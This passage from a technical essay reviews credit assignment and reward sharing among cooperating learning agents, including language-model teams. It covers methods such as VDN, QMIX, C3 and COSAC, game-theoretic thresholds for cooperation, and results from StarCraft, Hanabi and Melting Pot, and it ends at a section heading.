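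The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents, and five agents with ten actions each already have 100,000. COMA avoids listing them all by giving the critic the other agents' actions as input, so that it outputs only ten values, one for each action of the agent in question. The critic still has to predict well across all joint actions, including those the team has rarely tried, and any error becomes an error in the credit. A later paper that shares some authors with COMA describes such a critic as impractical for more than a handful of agents.

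### Splitting the team's value into parts

A second family of methods learns a separate value for each agent, with the constraint that the values combine into a prediction of the team's reward. Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition network, VDN, simply adds them:

Q_tot = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

Each Q_i depends only on what agent i has observed, h_i, and on its action. Training uses no individual rewards. It adjusts all the Q_i together until their sum predicts the team reward, and the division among agents comes from which observations and actions occur with which rewards. Each agent takes the action with the highest Q_i, which also maximizes the sum. In the fetching task, each of the two agents' learned values mostly rose before that agent's own pickups and deliveries.

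The sum fails when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives a game in which two agents earn 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Choosing B adds 1 if the partner chose A and 7 if the partner chose B, so no single contribution for B fits both cases. The best additive fit values both choosing B at 6.5 instead of 8.

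That error can change behavior. In Rashid and colleagues' test, one agent first decides whether the pair will play this game or another that always gives a reward of 7. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for the best outcome of this game, so its agents chose the guaranteed 7. Agents trained with Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, learned the correct value and received 8.

QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function, which a further network adjusts according to the full state of the game. The only constraint is that raising one agent's value must never lower the team's:

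∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

This still lets each agent pick its own best action without consulting the others, but it requires an agent's actions to rank in the same order whatever its teammates do at that moment. If the payoff when both agents choose A rises from 0 to 2, an agent should choose A when its partner chooses A and B when its partner chooses B. QMIX cannot represent these payoffs exactly, although it still finds the best pair of actions here.

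Cooperation is harder to learn when failed attempts are penalized. Suppose two robots earn 10 if they lift a crate together, lose 10 if only one lifts, and earn nothing if neither does. While each lifts one time in ten, lifting brings an average of −8 and holding back brings −1, so both learn to leave the crate alone. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes this pattern, called relative overgeneralization, as a known weakness of methods that split the team's value. The robots become idle like the weaker soccer player, except that here both agents hold back.

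### Shapley credit

The difference rewards in the robot example add up to 1, although the team scored 2. Someone who wanted to divide the score among the robots would need shares that add up to the whole. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, provides them. It adds the agents to the team one at a time, records how much the score rises when agent i joins, and averages over every possible order:

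φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that exclude agent i, and v(S) is what group S would score alone. A and B each get 0.5 because each is first to reach site 1 in half of the orders. C gets 1.

The formula needs a score for every possible subgroup. Ten agents have 1,024 subgroups, so in practice designers have to sample or approximate. The formula also assumes that scoring part of a team makes sense, which is doubtful when, for example, the programmer is missing and there is no program to score.

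Shapley credit can also reverse the team's ranking of actions, so shares that suit dividing a fixed payment can be the wrong reward for training. Suppose site 1 is worth 3, site 2 is worth 1, and agent B is already on site 1. If agent A joins B, the team scores 3 and A's Shapley share is 1.5. If A goes to site 2, the team scores 4 but A's share is only 1. Training on the Shapley share would therefore lead A to duplicate B's work, whereas the difference reward would give A 0 for site 1 and 1 for site 2.

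### Team reward alone on StarCraft tasks

The standard comparison of these methods used small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings, and the team earns reward for damage, kills and winning. Rashid and colleagues, who introduced this test, found that QMIX had the highest win rate across 14 scenarios. VDN and even agents that learned separately did clearly better than COMA.

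These rankings did not last. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained each agent on the team reward with PPO, a general-purpose algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy. The method evaluated each agent's actions against a prediction based only on that agent's observations, and it did not estimate the agent's contribution to the team reward. It matched or beat QMIX on several of the hardest maps.

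Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, repeated the comparison on 23 maps. PPO with local predictions had a median win rate at least as high as QMIX's on 21 of them and trailed by about two percentage points or less on the other two. On a map with six units against eight, PPO won 84% of battles and QMIX won 9%. PPO was also well ahead on soccer drills in which all players shared the sum of their rewards. With three attackers against one defender, it succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 8% for QMIX.

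The two studies disagree about the effect of giving the prediction network the full state of the game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that this made PPO much worse on hard maps, and they cite a win rate of 0% on one of them. Yu and colleagues' version won at least 98% of its battles on the same map. Such a large difference between two implementations of the same idea suggests that the details of training affected the scores at least as much as how credit was assigned.

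Several features of the StarCraft tasks make a shared reward easier to learn from. Rewards for damage arrive throughout the battle, so an agent doesn't have to trace a win back through hundreds of actions. The agents also shared one network, which protects against lazy agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that because units act over many steps, they can coordinate one after another instead of having to find the right combination of actions at once. Their algorithm could in principle suffer from relative overgeneralization, but they found no sign of it in these battles.

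In the card game Hanabi, players must infer their own cards from teammates' hints. With two players, Yu and colleagues' PPO agents averaged 24.0 points using local predictions and 23.9 using predictions from the full state. With five players, PPO did worse with local predictions, averaging 20.8 points compared with 23.0 using the full state, and VDN scored 21.3. This fits the idea that a shared reward is harder to explain from one agent's viewpoint in larger teams, although five-player Hanabi differs from the two-player game in other ways.

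The comparisons show that good play on these tasks did not require a credit estimate, and Zarov and colleagues cite them in support of the flat team credit they use for language models. They do not show that credit assignment is useless, because PPO was compared with algorithms that differed from it in many respects, not with a version of PPO that had a credit estimate added.

### Re-running a team of language models

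One of the old obstacles is easier to overcome in teams of language models. If the agents communicate only through text, a designer can restore the conversation up to any message, replace that message and let the other agents continue from there. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, C3, on this.

At a chosen point in a recorded run, C3 has the agent write several alternative messages from the same context. The rest of the team then continues the run from each alternative, once or several times, until the final reward. The advantage of a message is the average reward of its continuations minus the average for the other alternatives. This is close to an aristocrat utility, but it uses actual runs instead of a critic's predictions.

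Replacing a message has an advantage over deleting an agent, because deletion leaves the agent's teammates with an input they would not normally see. Chen and colleagues prove that this can bias the estimate, and that more runs do not reduce the bias. The bias is the same for every alternative message at that point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

With n alternatives and a total of B continuations at one decision point, the variance of each advantage is

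σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the final reward after a given message. Four alternatives with four continuations each give σ²/3. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and the measured noise stayed within 10% of it in workflows with two to ten decision points.

Team size still matters in two ways. σ² includes the variation caused by every teammate that acts after the message, and a fixed budget of continuations has to cover all the decision points. Eight continuations for an entire run are too few for a team with five decision points, because comparing at least two alternatives at each point takes ten.

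Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team of two, where one agent plans and the other solves the problem. They compared C3's ranking of messages, based on four continuations per message, with a reference ranking based on 16. The rank correlation was 0.69, almost as high as the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. A team trained with C3 scored 8.3 percentage points higher on a set of math problems than one trained with a method that gives both agents the same team-level credit. This is good evidence for C3 in small teams whose work consists of text, though the training result covers only two agents.

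This approach depends on the text containing everything relevant. Chen and colleagues do not claim that it works for teams acting on an outside world that cannot be restored to an earlier state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives an example of how logged text can mislead. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines an agent's action, and the reward in the log is always 1. A world where the action helps and a world where it hurts can produce identical logs, because the log never contains the action the coin did not select. No amount of such data is enough to determine even whether the credit should be positive or negative.

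### Estimating credit by regression

Re-running is expensive when each reward takes a long time to compute. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, instead estimate credit from runs the team has already completed. Their agents act in a fixed order, and each sees what the earlier ones did. The credit for agent k is the expected team reward given everything up to and including its action, minus the expected reward given only what came before:

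A_k = E[R | a_1, …, a_k] − E[R | a_1, …, a_k−1]

COSAC estimates these expectations with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps coefficients small when data are scarce. It sorts each agent's outputs into a few categories, such as the answer it chose, and fits the team reward as a sum of one contribution per agent. It then samples how later agents would respond to different actions and scores those continuations with the fitted sum. Each agent thus gets credit for its own contribution and for its influence on later agents, without evaluating the real reward again.

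The additive fit has the same weakness as VDN. In a game that gives two agents a reward of 1 if their numbers are both odd or both even and −1 otherwise, neither number has any value on its own. COSAC fell short of the best possible reward by an average of 0.144, compared with 0.104 for plain shared credit, so a poor credit estimate was worse than none. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced the shortfall to 0.084. The number of such terms grows rapidly with the number of agents whose actions interact.

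Where contributions do add up, better credit matters more in larger teams, as the variance calculation predicts. In simulations with 16 agents, COSAC's credit estimates had about a thirtieth of the squared error of shared credit. The effect on learning was smaller. Averaged over rewards with different degrees of interaction, the shortfall with two agents was 0.125 for COSAC and 0.116 for shared credit. With ten agents, it was 0.102 for COSAC and 0.125 for shared credit. Shared credit's shortfall rose only slightly as the team grew fivefold, so the much noisier credit did not slow learning much.

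Deshmukh and colleagues also varied the reward in a team of four small language models that answered ten multiple-choice science questions. The reward was a mixture of individual correctness and consensus, with a weight α on the first:

r = α·r_ind + (1 − α)·r_cons

r_ind is the fraction of the four agents that answered correctly. r_cons is the fraction that chose the most common answer if that answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

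| α | Mean reward in training: shared credit | C3 | COSAC | Final reward: shared credit | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (consensus) | 0.663 | 0.564 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.650 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.689 | 0.629 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.806 | 0.925 |
| 1 (individual correctness) | 0.738 | 0.615 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.625 | 0.903 |

The formula averages individual correctness over all four agents, so it is a team-level score despite its name. α is therefore not a team weight, and even at α = 1 an agent's reward rises when its teammates answer correctly. When the most common answer is correct, r_ind equals r_cons, because the agents that chose that answer are exactly those that answered correctly. The two differ only when the most common answer is wrong. If one agent is right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, for example, r_ind is 0.25 and r_cons is 0.

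The same answers can therefore never score higher at α = 0 than at α = 1, so differences between rows partly reflect the scoring rule. Comparisons within a row are safer. COSAC learned faster at every setting, but shared credit finished slightly ahead at α = 1. With just ten questions, COSAC's lead in mean training reward is more than twice its standard error only at α = 0.5, assuming the methods' results are independent. C3 scored low because it needs more reward calls per run, so Deshmukh and colleagues cut its batch from eight runs to two to keep the total number of calls similar.

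In one of the paper's recorded runs, the first and last of the four agents answered correctly and the middle two did not, for a team reward of 0.5. Shared credit gave all four an advantage of −0.016, which provides almost no information about any of them. COSAC's regression gave the two correct agents 0.040 and 0.138 and the other two −0.109 each.

On programming tasks, a team with a planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finisher had a mean training reward of 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with shared credit. Most of that difference came from one of the ten tasks, converting degrees to radians, and in 22 of 30 paired runs both methods ended at the same reward. In these small teams, then, individual credit mostly sped up learning and only sometimes improved the final result.

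## How much sharing makes cooperation the better choice

Agents that keep part of their own reward get a clearer learning signal, but they also keep some reason to act selfishly. In games with simple payoffs, a designer can calculate how much of their own reward agents can keep before selfish behavior becomes the better choice.

### The threshold in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Each agent keeps a share s of its own payoff and receives 1 − s of its partner's.

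If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. If the partner defects, the agent gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.8. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning better whatever the partner does, only when s is below 0.6. For a pair, s = 1 − τ/2, so the team weight τ has to be above 0.8.

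| Retained share s | Team weight τ | Partner cooperates: cooperate or defect | Partner defects: cooperate or defect | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 or 4.5 | 0.5 or 1 | Both defect |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 or 3.5 | 1.5 or 1 | One cooperates, one defects |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 or 2.5 | 2.5 or 1 | Both cooperate |

When s is between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. At s = 0.7, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 1.5. The cooperator earns nothing itself, but it receives 30% of its partner's 5, and it would get only 1 if it defected too. One agent exploits the other, and neither would gain by switching alone. The pair's total is 5, compared with 2 for mutual defection and 6 for mutual cooperation, so a designer who looks only at the total might think sharing had nearly solved the problem.

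The payoffs don't determine which agent serves. If both agents run the same network and can't tell their roles apart, they can't coordinate on who serves. In their only equilibrium at s = 0.7, each cooperates half the time, for an average total of 4.5.

The same calculation works for any group that splits the shared part equally. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by g and raises the rewards of the other n − 1 agents by L in total. Cooperating is better when

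sg < (1 − s)L/(n − 1), or equivalently s < L/(L + (n − 1)g)

In the game above, g is 2 and L is 3 against a cooperator, while g is 1 and L is 4 against a defector. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, g is 1 and L is 3 whatever the partner does, so that game has a single threshold, s = 0.75, and no range of s in which one agent exploits the other.

### Paying into a common fund

In a public goods game, each of n agents has 1 unit that it can contribute to a common fund. The fund multiplies everything it receives by k and divides the result equally among all n agents, including those that contributed nothing. An agent that contributes its unit gets k/n back from it. If k is between 1 and n, the agent loses 1 − k/n while the group gains k − 1.

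With shared rewards, the agent bears only a fraction s of that loss. Each of the other n − 1 agents gains k/n and passes on a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of it. The agent's net gain from paying in is

−s(1 − k/n) + (1 − s)k/n = k/n − s

Contributing is therefore better when s is below k/n. The table gives this limit on s for k = 2. Its last column uses the noise formula from the previous section, which assumes that individual rewards fluctuate independently.

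| Agents | Share kept under full sharing | Share must be below | τ must be above | Experience needed at the threshold, compared with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.6 times |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.833 | 2 times |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 25 times |

In the large group, more sharing strengthens the incentive to cooperate but also adds noise. At τ = 0.9, which avoids almost all the noise of full sharing, each of a hundred agents would keep about 11% of its own reward. That is five times the limit, so none would have a reason to contribute. The conflict is mild in small groups. The limit for seven agents happens to lie within the range of 0.25 to 0.33 that Willis and colleagues measured in 2025 for two simulated dilemmas, Commons Harvest and Clean Up.

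Cooperation can also increase in stages as s falls. Willis and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the fund multiplies each agent's contribution by one rate up to a cutoff and by a lower rate beyond it. With five agents and rates of 3 and 2, agents contribute nothing when s is above 0.6, contribute up to the cutoff when s is between 0.4 and 0.6, and contribute everything when s is below 0.4.

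### Who affects whom

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call the limit on s the symmetrical self-interest level, s*. It is the largest share of its reward that every agent can keep while cooperation remains dominant, if each splits the rest equally among the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, s* is 0.6, and in the public goods game it is k/n. At exactly s*, an agent can be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

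An equal split wastes reward on agents that have no influence on the giver. Willis and colleagues show this with two three-agent versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. In one version, a cooperator gives away 3, split equally between the other two agents. In the other, the agents form a ring and a cooperator gives the whole 3 to one neighbor. The symmetrical level is 0.6 in both versions because g and L are the same.

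In the ring, though, each agent depends on only one other. If it gives a quarter of its reward to the neighbor that helps it and nothing to anyone else, that neighbor loses 0.75 × 1 by cooperating and gains 0.25 × 3, which is just enough to offset the loss. Every agent can then keep 0.75 of its reward. Among the arrangements that support cooperation, Willis and colleagues look for the one that leaves the most to whichever agent keeps the least. They call the share that agent keeps the general self-interest level, g*.

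The two levels can differ greatly in larger groups. The table gives the general level for n = 100 agents when a cooperator gives away c = 3 in each interaction and a defector takes d = 1. The symmetrical level is c/(c + d(n − 1)), or about 0.03, in all four cases.

| Who is affected by an agent's choice | General level | With 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbor in a ring | c/(c + d) | 0.75 |
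| Everyone in a ring, half as much with each step of distance | approaches c/(c + 4d) | 0.43 |
| Everyone equally | c/(c + d(n − 1)) | 0.03 |
| A central agent affects all the others, and they affect only it | c/(c + d(n − 1)) | 0.03 |

The number of agents matters less here than how many others one agent has to reward. Group size makes no difference in the first row, since each agent needs to reward only one neighbor however long the ring is. In the last row, each outer agent also depends on just one other, but the central agent has to divide its reward among 99 partners. Each partner gets a stake of about 1%, too small to outweigh more than 3% of its own reward.

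Finding the best arrangement requires listing every combination of choices. Willis and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. Solving a game with 17 agents took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each additional agent roughly tripled the time. The method therefore suits small games with known payoffs and cannot be applied directly to a game like Dota 2.

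A uniform τ can make a division of labor worthwhile, but it can't settle which agent takes which role. Willis and colleagues give a three-agent game whose total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. With s at 0.6, there is an equilibrium for each choice of defector, so the agents still have to coordinate on one. An unequal arrangement can make one of these outcomes dominant, but the agents that keep the least then keep only 3/11 of their own reward.

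### A bonus on the group's total

Apt and Schäfer measure the same conflict in another way. They add α times the group's total to each agent's own reward, and define the selfishness level as the smallest α that makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium. They calculate it by dividing an agent's gain from deviating from that outcome by the group's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lone defector gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so α is 2. With n = 2 agents, this converts to τ = αn/(1 + αn) = 0.8, the same threshold we found above.

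The two measures can differ on how group size affects the dilemma. In one of Apt and Schäfer's games, each cooperator gives up 1 so that every other agent gets 2. The selfishness level is 1 for a pair, 1/7 for five agents and 1/197 for a hundred, and they conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows. But the limit on the retained share is 2/3 at every size. The selfishness level falls because it multiplies the group's total reward, and each agent's cooperation adds more to that total in a larger group.

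Apt and Schäfer find that no finite bonus is enough for some games. In their model of a common resource, agents choose how much to use, and the yield per unit falls as total use rises. If the group uses an amount t, its total payoff is t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 0.5. If one agent then uses slightly more, its own payoff rises in proportion to the extra amount, while the group's total falls only in proportion to the square of that amount. A small enough increase therefore always benefits the agent, unless τ is exactly 1. The same is true of firms choosing how much to produce, where "cooperation" would mean a cartel.

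Partial sharing can help even when the selfishness level is infinite. With five agents, total use in the equilibrium where the resource survives is t = (1 − 0.8τ)/(1.2 − 0.8τ), which falls as the degree of sharing, τ, increases.

| Team weight τ | Total use | Payoff as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

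When agents choose between two actions, sharing may have no effect until it crosses a threshold. But agents in simulated worlds often choose an amount, and then each increase in τ can improve the result a little.

### Shared output and private effort

These thresholds assume that agents share every consequence of an action, including any loss to the agent that takes it. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which members share the output but each bears the burden of its own effort.

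Suppose each of five agents chooses an effort e, which adds e to the team's output and gives the agent a penalty of e²/2. Team output minus total penalties is highest when every agent chooses e = 1.

| Reward of each agent | Effort it chooses | Team's output minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| Own output minus own cost | 1 | 2.5 |
| Average output minus own cost | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average output minus average cost | 1 | 2.5 |
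| Team's total output minus own cost | 1 | 2.5 |

In the second row, an agent receives only a fifth of what its effort produces but bears the full burden of that effort, so it works a fifth as hard. The agents free-ride even though they share their output completely. Sharing makes things worse here, because an agent rewarded for its own output would have worked at the best level. Holmstrom's teams can't reward agents that way because nobody can observe who produced what.

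Dividing the output unequally doesn't help either. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof for every rule whose payments depend only on total output and add up to it. Suppose everyone works at the best level and one agent slacks off, lowering output by a small amount ε. At the best level, the effort it saves is also worth about ε, so deterring it requires cutting its pay by at least that much. But total output doesn't show who slacked off, so the rule has to cut each of the n agents' pay by about ε, or about nε in total. Since payments must add up to output, total pay can fall by only ε, so this is impossible with more than one agent.

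The solution is to leave some output undistributed. In the example, a rule could pay each agent 0.9 if output reaches 5 and nothing otherwise. When the agents meet the target, half a unit of output goes to no one. An agent that slacks off while the others work loses 0.9 and saves at most 0.5. But everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium under this rule, because no agent can profitably reach the target alone. Holmstrom argues that someone outside the team should administer payments that don't add up to the output.

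A designer who trains agents is already in that position, and can either reward every agent with the team's total output, as in the last row of the table, or share the penalties along with the output, as in the third. Sharing penalties means applying the same formula to penalties for effort, damage or computing time as to the rewards they help produce, as Berner and colleagues did with the penalty for a hero's death. Jha and colleagues' language-model teams share the penalty for text, so an agent has no individual reason to write too little.

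Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, apply Holmstrom's argument to teams of software agents that share success but bear their own computing costs. They call the result universal shirking, although the agents in the table still do a fifth of the best amount of work. They distinguish two remedies: giving an agent a stake in its teammates' welfare and lowering the private cost of its effort. Either can work in the example, where dividing that cost by five restores full effort. Their evidence comes from solving the model for 3,125 combinations of settings and fitting it to the history of an open-source project, so it doesn't show how trained agents would respond.

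### Reaching the better of two equilibria

In a Stag Hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the difficulty is reaching it. Two agents each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Suppose each gets 2 if both hunt, a forager always gets 1, and an agent that hunts alone gets −2. Both agents hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both foraging.

A selfish agent hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt at least 75% of the time. Early in training, when partners act almost at random, the agent learns to forage, which makes hunting even less attractive to its partner. If the agent instead values its partner's reward as much as its own, foraging while the partner hunts is worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 to it rather than 1, because the partner gets −2 for hunting alone. The agent then hunts if it expects its partner to hunt at least 37.5% of the time.

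Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, prove that this holds for two-agent Stag Hunts in general. As either agent cares more about the other, learning leads to joint hunting from a wider range of starting beliefs. If one agent cares enough, both reach the better equilibrium, because its partner learns that hunting gives a higher reward. With the payoffs above, that agent would have to care only about its partner, because hunting alone hurts the agent and doesn't help the partner. With any less concern, sharing makes joint hunting more likely but doesn't make hunting dominant.

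The selfishness level does not capture this difficulty. It is 0 for every Stag Hunt because hunting together is already an equilibrium without a bonus. Willis and colleagues instead require cooperation to be dominant, and they find a limit of s = 2/3 for a version in which hunting helps the partner even if the partner forages.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents on these games. In pairs, one prosocial agent, which valued its partner's reward as much as its own, helped almost as much as two. In groups of five, making only the central agent prosocial helped greatly when the other four played only with it, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In another five-agent game, effort reduced each agent's own reward, and the lowest effort determined the group's result. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial, probably because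 one agent's extra effort achieves nothing until every other agent matches it.

The pattern carried over to two-agent games on a small grid. In one, a plant gave 1 point to an agent that picked it young, but 2 points to each agent if either picked it after it matured. A single prosocial agent helped in this game because its partner could easily learn to wait once the prosocial agent was waiting. It helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearest agent. Agents there tended to run into the stag alone and learned to avoid it, whether or not they were prosocial.

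A prosocial agent also takes risks. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a selfish partner may exploit it in a social dilemma, and that it will hunt alone if its partner can't learn to hunt. They also expect the extra reward term to slow learning when an agent has little effect on others, which is the noise problem from the previous section.

### When sharing makes the worst equilibrium worse

Sharing can also trap agents in a bad equilibrium that selfish agents would leave. This can happen in congestion games, where agents choose routes or other resources that slow down as more agents use them.

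Suppose agents A, B and C each have a main road, with a delay equal to the number of users, and a side road, with a delay of 0.6 per user. An agent's short route uses its own two roads. Its long route uses the other two agents' main roads and one of their side roads (B's for A, C's for B and A's for C). If everyone takes the short route, each has a delay of 1.6, for a total of 4.8. If everyone takes the long route, each has a delay of 4.6, for a total of 13.8.

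When all three agents start on their long routes, a selfish A switches to its short route, which cuts its own delay from 4.6 to 4.2 and raises C's from 4.6 to 5.2. B's delay stays the same. B and C then gain by switching too, and the group reaches the best outcome. Under full sharing, A doesn't switch, because switching would cut its own delay by 0.4 but raise C's by 0.6. The total delay would have to rise to 14 before it could fall to 4.8, so no agent switches first. In this example, the agents stay on the long routes whenever τ is above about 0.86.

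The price of anarchy measures how bad such traps can be. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For games in which delays rise linearly with the number of users, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, cite an exact bound by Caragiannis and colleagues:

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

Here α is the weight on the group's total cost, and 1 − α is the weight on the agent's own. The bound is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 when agents care only about the total. The worst-case outcome can therefore be worse when agents care more about the group.

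By contrast, the bound for the best equilibrium improves as α rises. Apt and Schäfer report that its cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible total, a factor that falls from 2 to 1. Sharing makes the best outcome stable, but it can also stabilize bad outcomes. Neither bound determines which equilibrium learning agents will reach. An agent that explores, or a group that can switch routes together, could escape the bad equilibrium in the example.

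The effect also depends on the type of game. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* finds that altruism also makes the worst case worse in games where agents split the cost of facilities. The worst case stays the same in a class of games that includes competitions to build infrastructure, and the bound on it improves when every agent picks one resource from the same list.

A separate problem is that adding some altruists to a group of selfish agents can make the group worse off. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies traffic made up of very many drivers, some of whom care only about total congestion. The possible harm from adding altruists is greatest when they make up exactly half of the traffic and disappears as their share approaches zero or one. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in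 Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for the conditions under which altruists always reduce congestion.

### A test with evolved robots

Hamilton's rule in biology predicts that helping will spread when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their genetic relatedness. In a group that shares reward equally, an agent gives each teammate's reward a weight of (1 − s)/((n − 1)s) relative to its own. Replacing r with this weight, b with L and c with g gives the earlier condition for cooperation. Unrelated individuals correspond to τ = 0 and clones to τ = 1. In a group of eight, a relatedness of 0.5 corresponds to τ ≈ 0.89.

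In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule with simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall. Eight robots foraged together, each controlled by a neural network with 33 evolved connection weights. A robot that delivered an item could keep it, for a reward of c, or give it away, so that the other seven split a reward of b. The researchers formed groups with five levels of relatedness by placing different numbers of clones together, and tested each level with five ratios of c to b. They evolved 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations over 500 generations.

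In every case, robots came to share most of their items when r was above c/b and few when it was below. When r equaled c/b, neither behavior had an advantage, and sharing stayed near its initial level of half the items on average but varied far more between populations. The threshold held even though many mutations had large effects or changed several behaviors at once, which violates assumptions behind the original rule.

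This is good evidence that a simple threshold can predict the behavior of agents with complicated controllers. But the test was favorable, because the benefit of a shared item didn't depend on what the other robots did. The Prisoner's Dilemma at the start of this section lacks that property, so it has two thresholds instead of one.

The robots also became altruistic in a different way from agents trained on a shared reward. Evolution favored a set of genes according to the success of all its copies, even though each robot's own reward never included what the others earned. In OpenAI Five, by contrast, copies of one network could learn to compete with each other at τ = 0, even though they are clones by Hamilton's measure.

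## What sharing does in simulated commons and public goods

Seven agents that had learned to act selfishly in two simulated worlds began to cooperate reliably once each kept less than about a third of its own reward. Willis and colleagues found this threshold in 2025 by training agents at successive levels of sharing, because the worlds are too complex to calculate it from a table of payoffs.

### Two apple-picking games

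Both worlds belong to Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games, and in both an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Commons Harvest, apples grow in six patches and grow back faster when more apples remain in the patch. Once a patch has no apples left, it stays empty for the rest of the game. The agent that takes the last apple gets its reward immediately, but all seven agents lose the apples that would have grown there.

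In an earlier version, from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an empty spot with at least three apples close by has a 5% chance of growing a new one at each step. The chance is 0.5% with only one apple close by and zero with none.

In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard beside a river that slowly fills with pollution. They grow more slowly as pollution rises and stop growing when it reaches 40%. Any agent can clean the river, but the cleaning action has a short range. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) notes that an agent therefore has to leave the orchard to clean and earns no reward while cleaning. In the short term, each agent would do best by picking apples while others clean. Cooperating in Clean Up thus means doing work that earns the agent nothing, whereas in Commons Harvest it means harvesting with restraint.

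### Raising the share step by step

Willis and colleagues first trained agents on purely selfish reward, starting with one agent and adding others until there were seven. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the patches alive, but groups of five to seven ate everything early and then had nothing. In a larger group, an agent that overharvests bears less of the damage.

They then lowered the retained share s from 0.77 to 0.14, which is full sharing for seven agents, in nine steps of 9,000 episodes each. They started from selfish policies because if even these agents switch to cooperation at some value of s, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that value.

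They ran the whole procedure five times with different random seeds and compared the group's total reward at each value of s with the best total, using Dunnett's test, which compares several conditions with one reference condition. They estimated the self-interest level s* as the largest s whose total was not significantly worse than the best (cutoff p = 0.1). The table gives the mean total near the threshold, with the standard deviation across the five runs in parentheses.

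| Retained share s | Team weight τ | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.64 | 208 (231) | |
| 0.33 | 0.78 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.82 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.91 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 0.95 | | 4,313 (504) |

The level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The change is abrupt in Commons Harvest. At s = 0.46 the standard deviation exceeds the mean, so outcomes varied widely between runs, but by s = 0.29 all five runs had recovered.

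Performance in Clean Up improves more gradually, so its estimate depends more on the statistical cutoff. The p-value at s = 0.29 was 0.06, so s = 0.29 would have counted as good enough under the more common cutoff of 0.05. The agents had also trained longer by the time they reached the lower values of s, which may explain some of the improvement.

Even with sharing, the seven agents in Commons Harvest earned less in total than a single agent earned alone. Willis and colleagues note that under full sharing, all seven would be better off if one harvested as the single agent did and the other six waited in an empty corner. This would be the best arrangement available here, but the agents didn't learn it in training.

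### Why partial sharing did best

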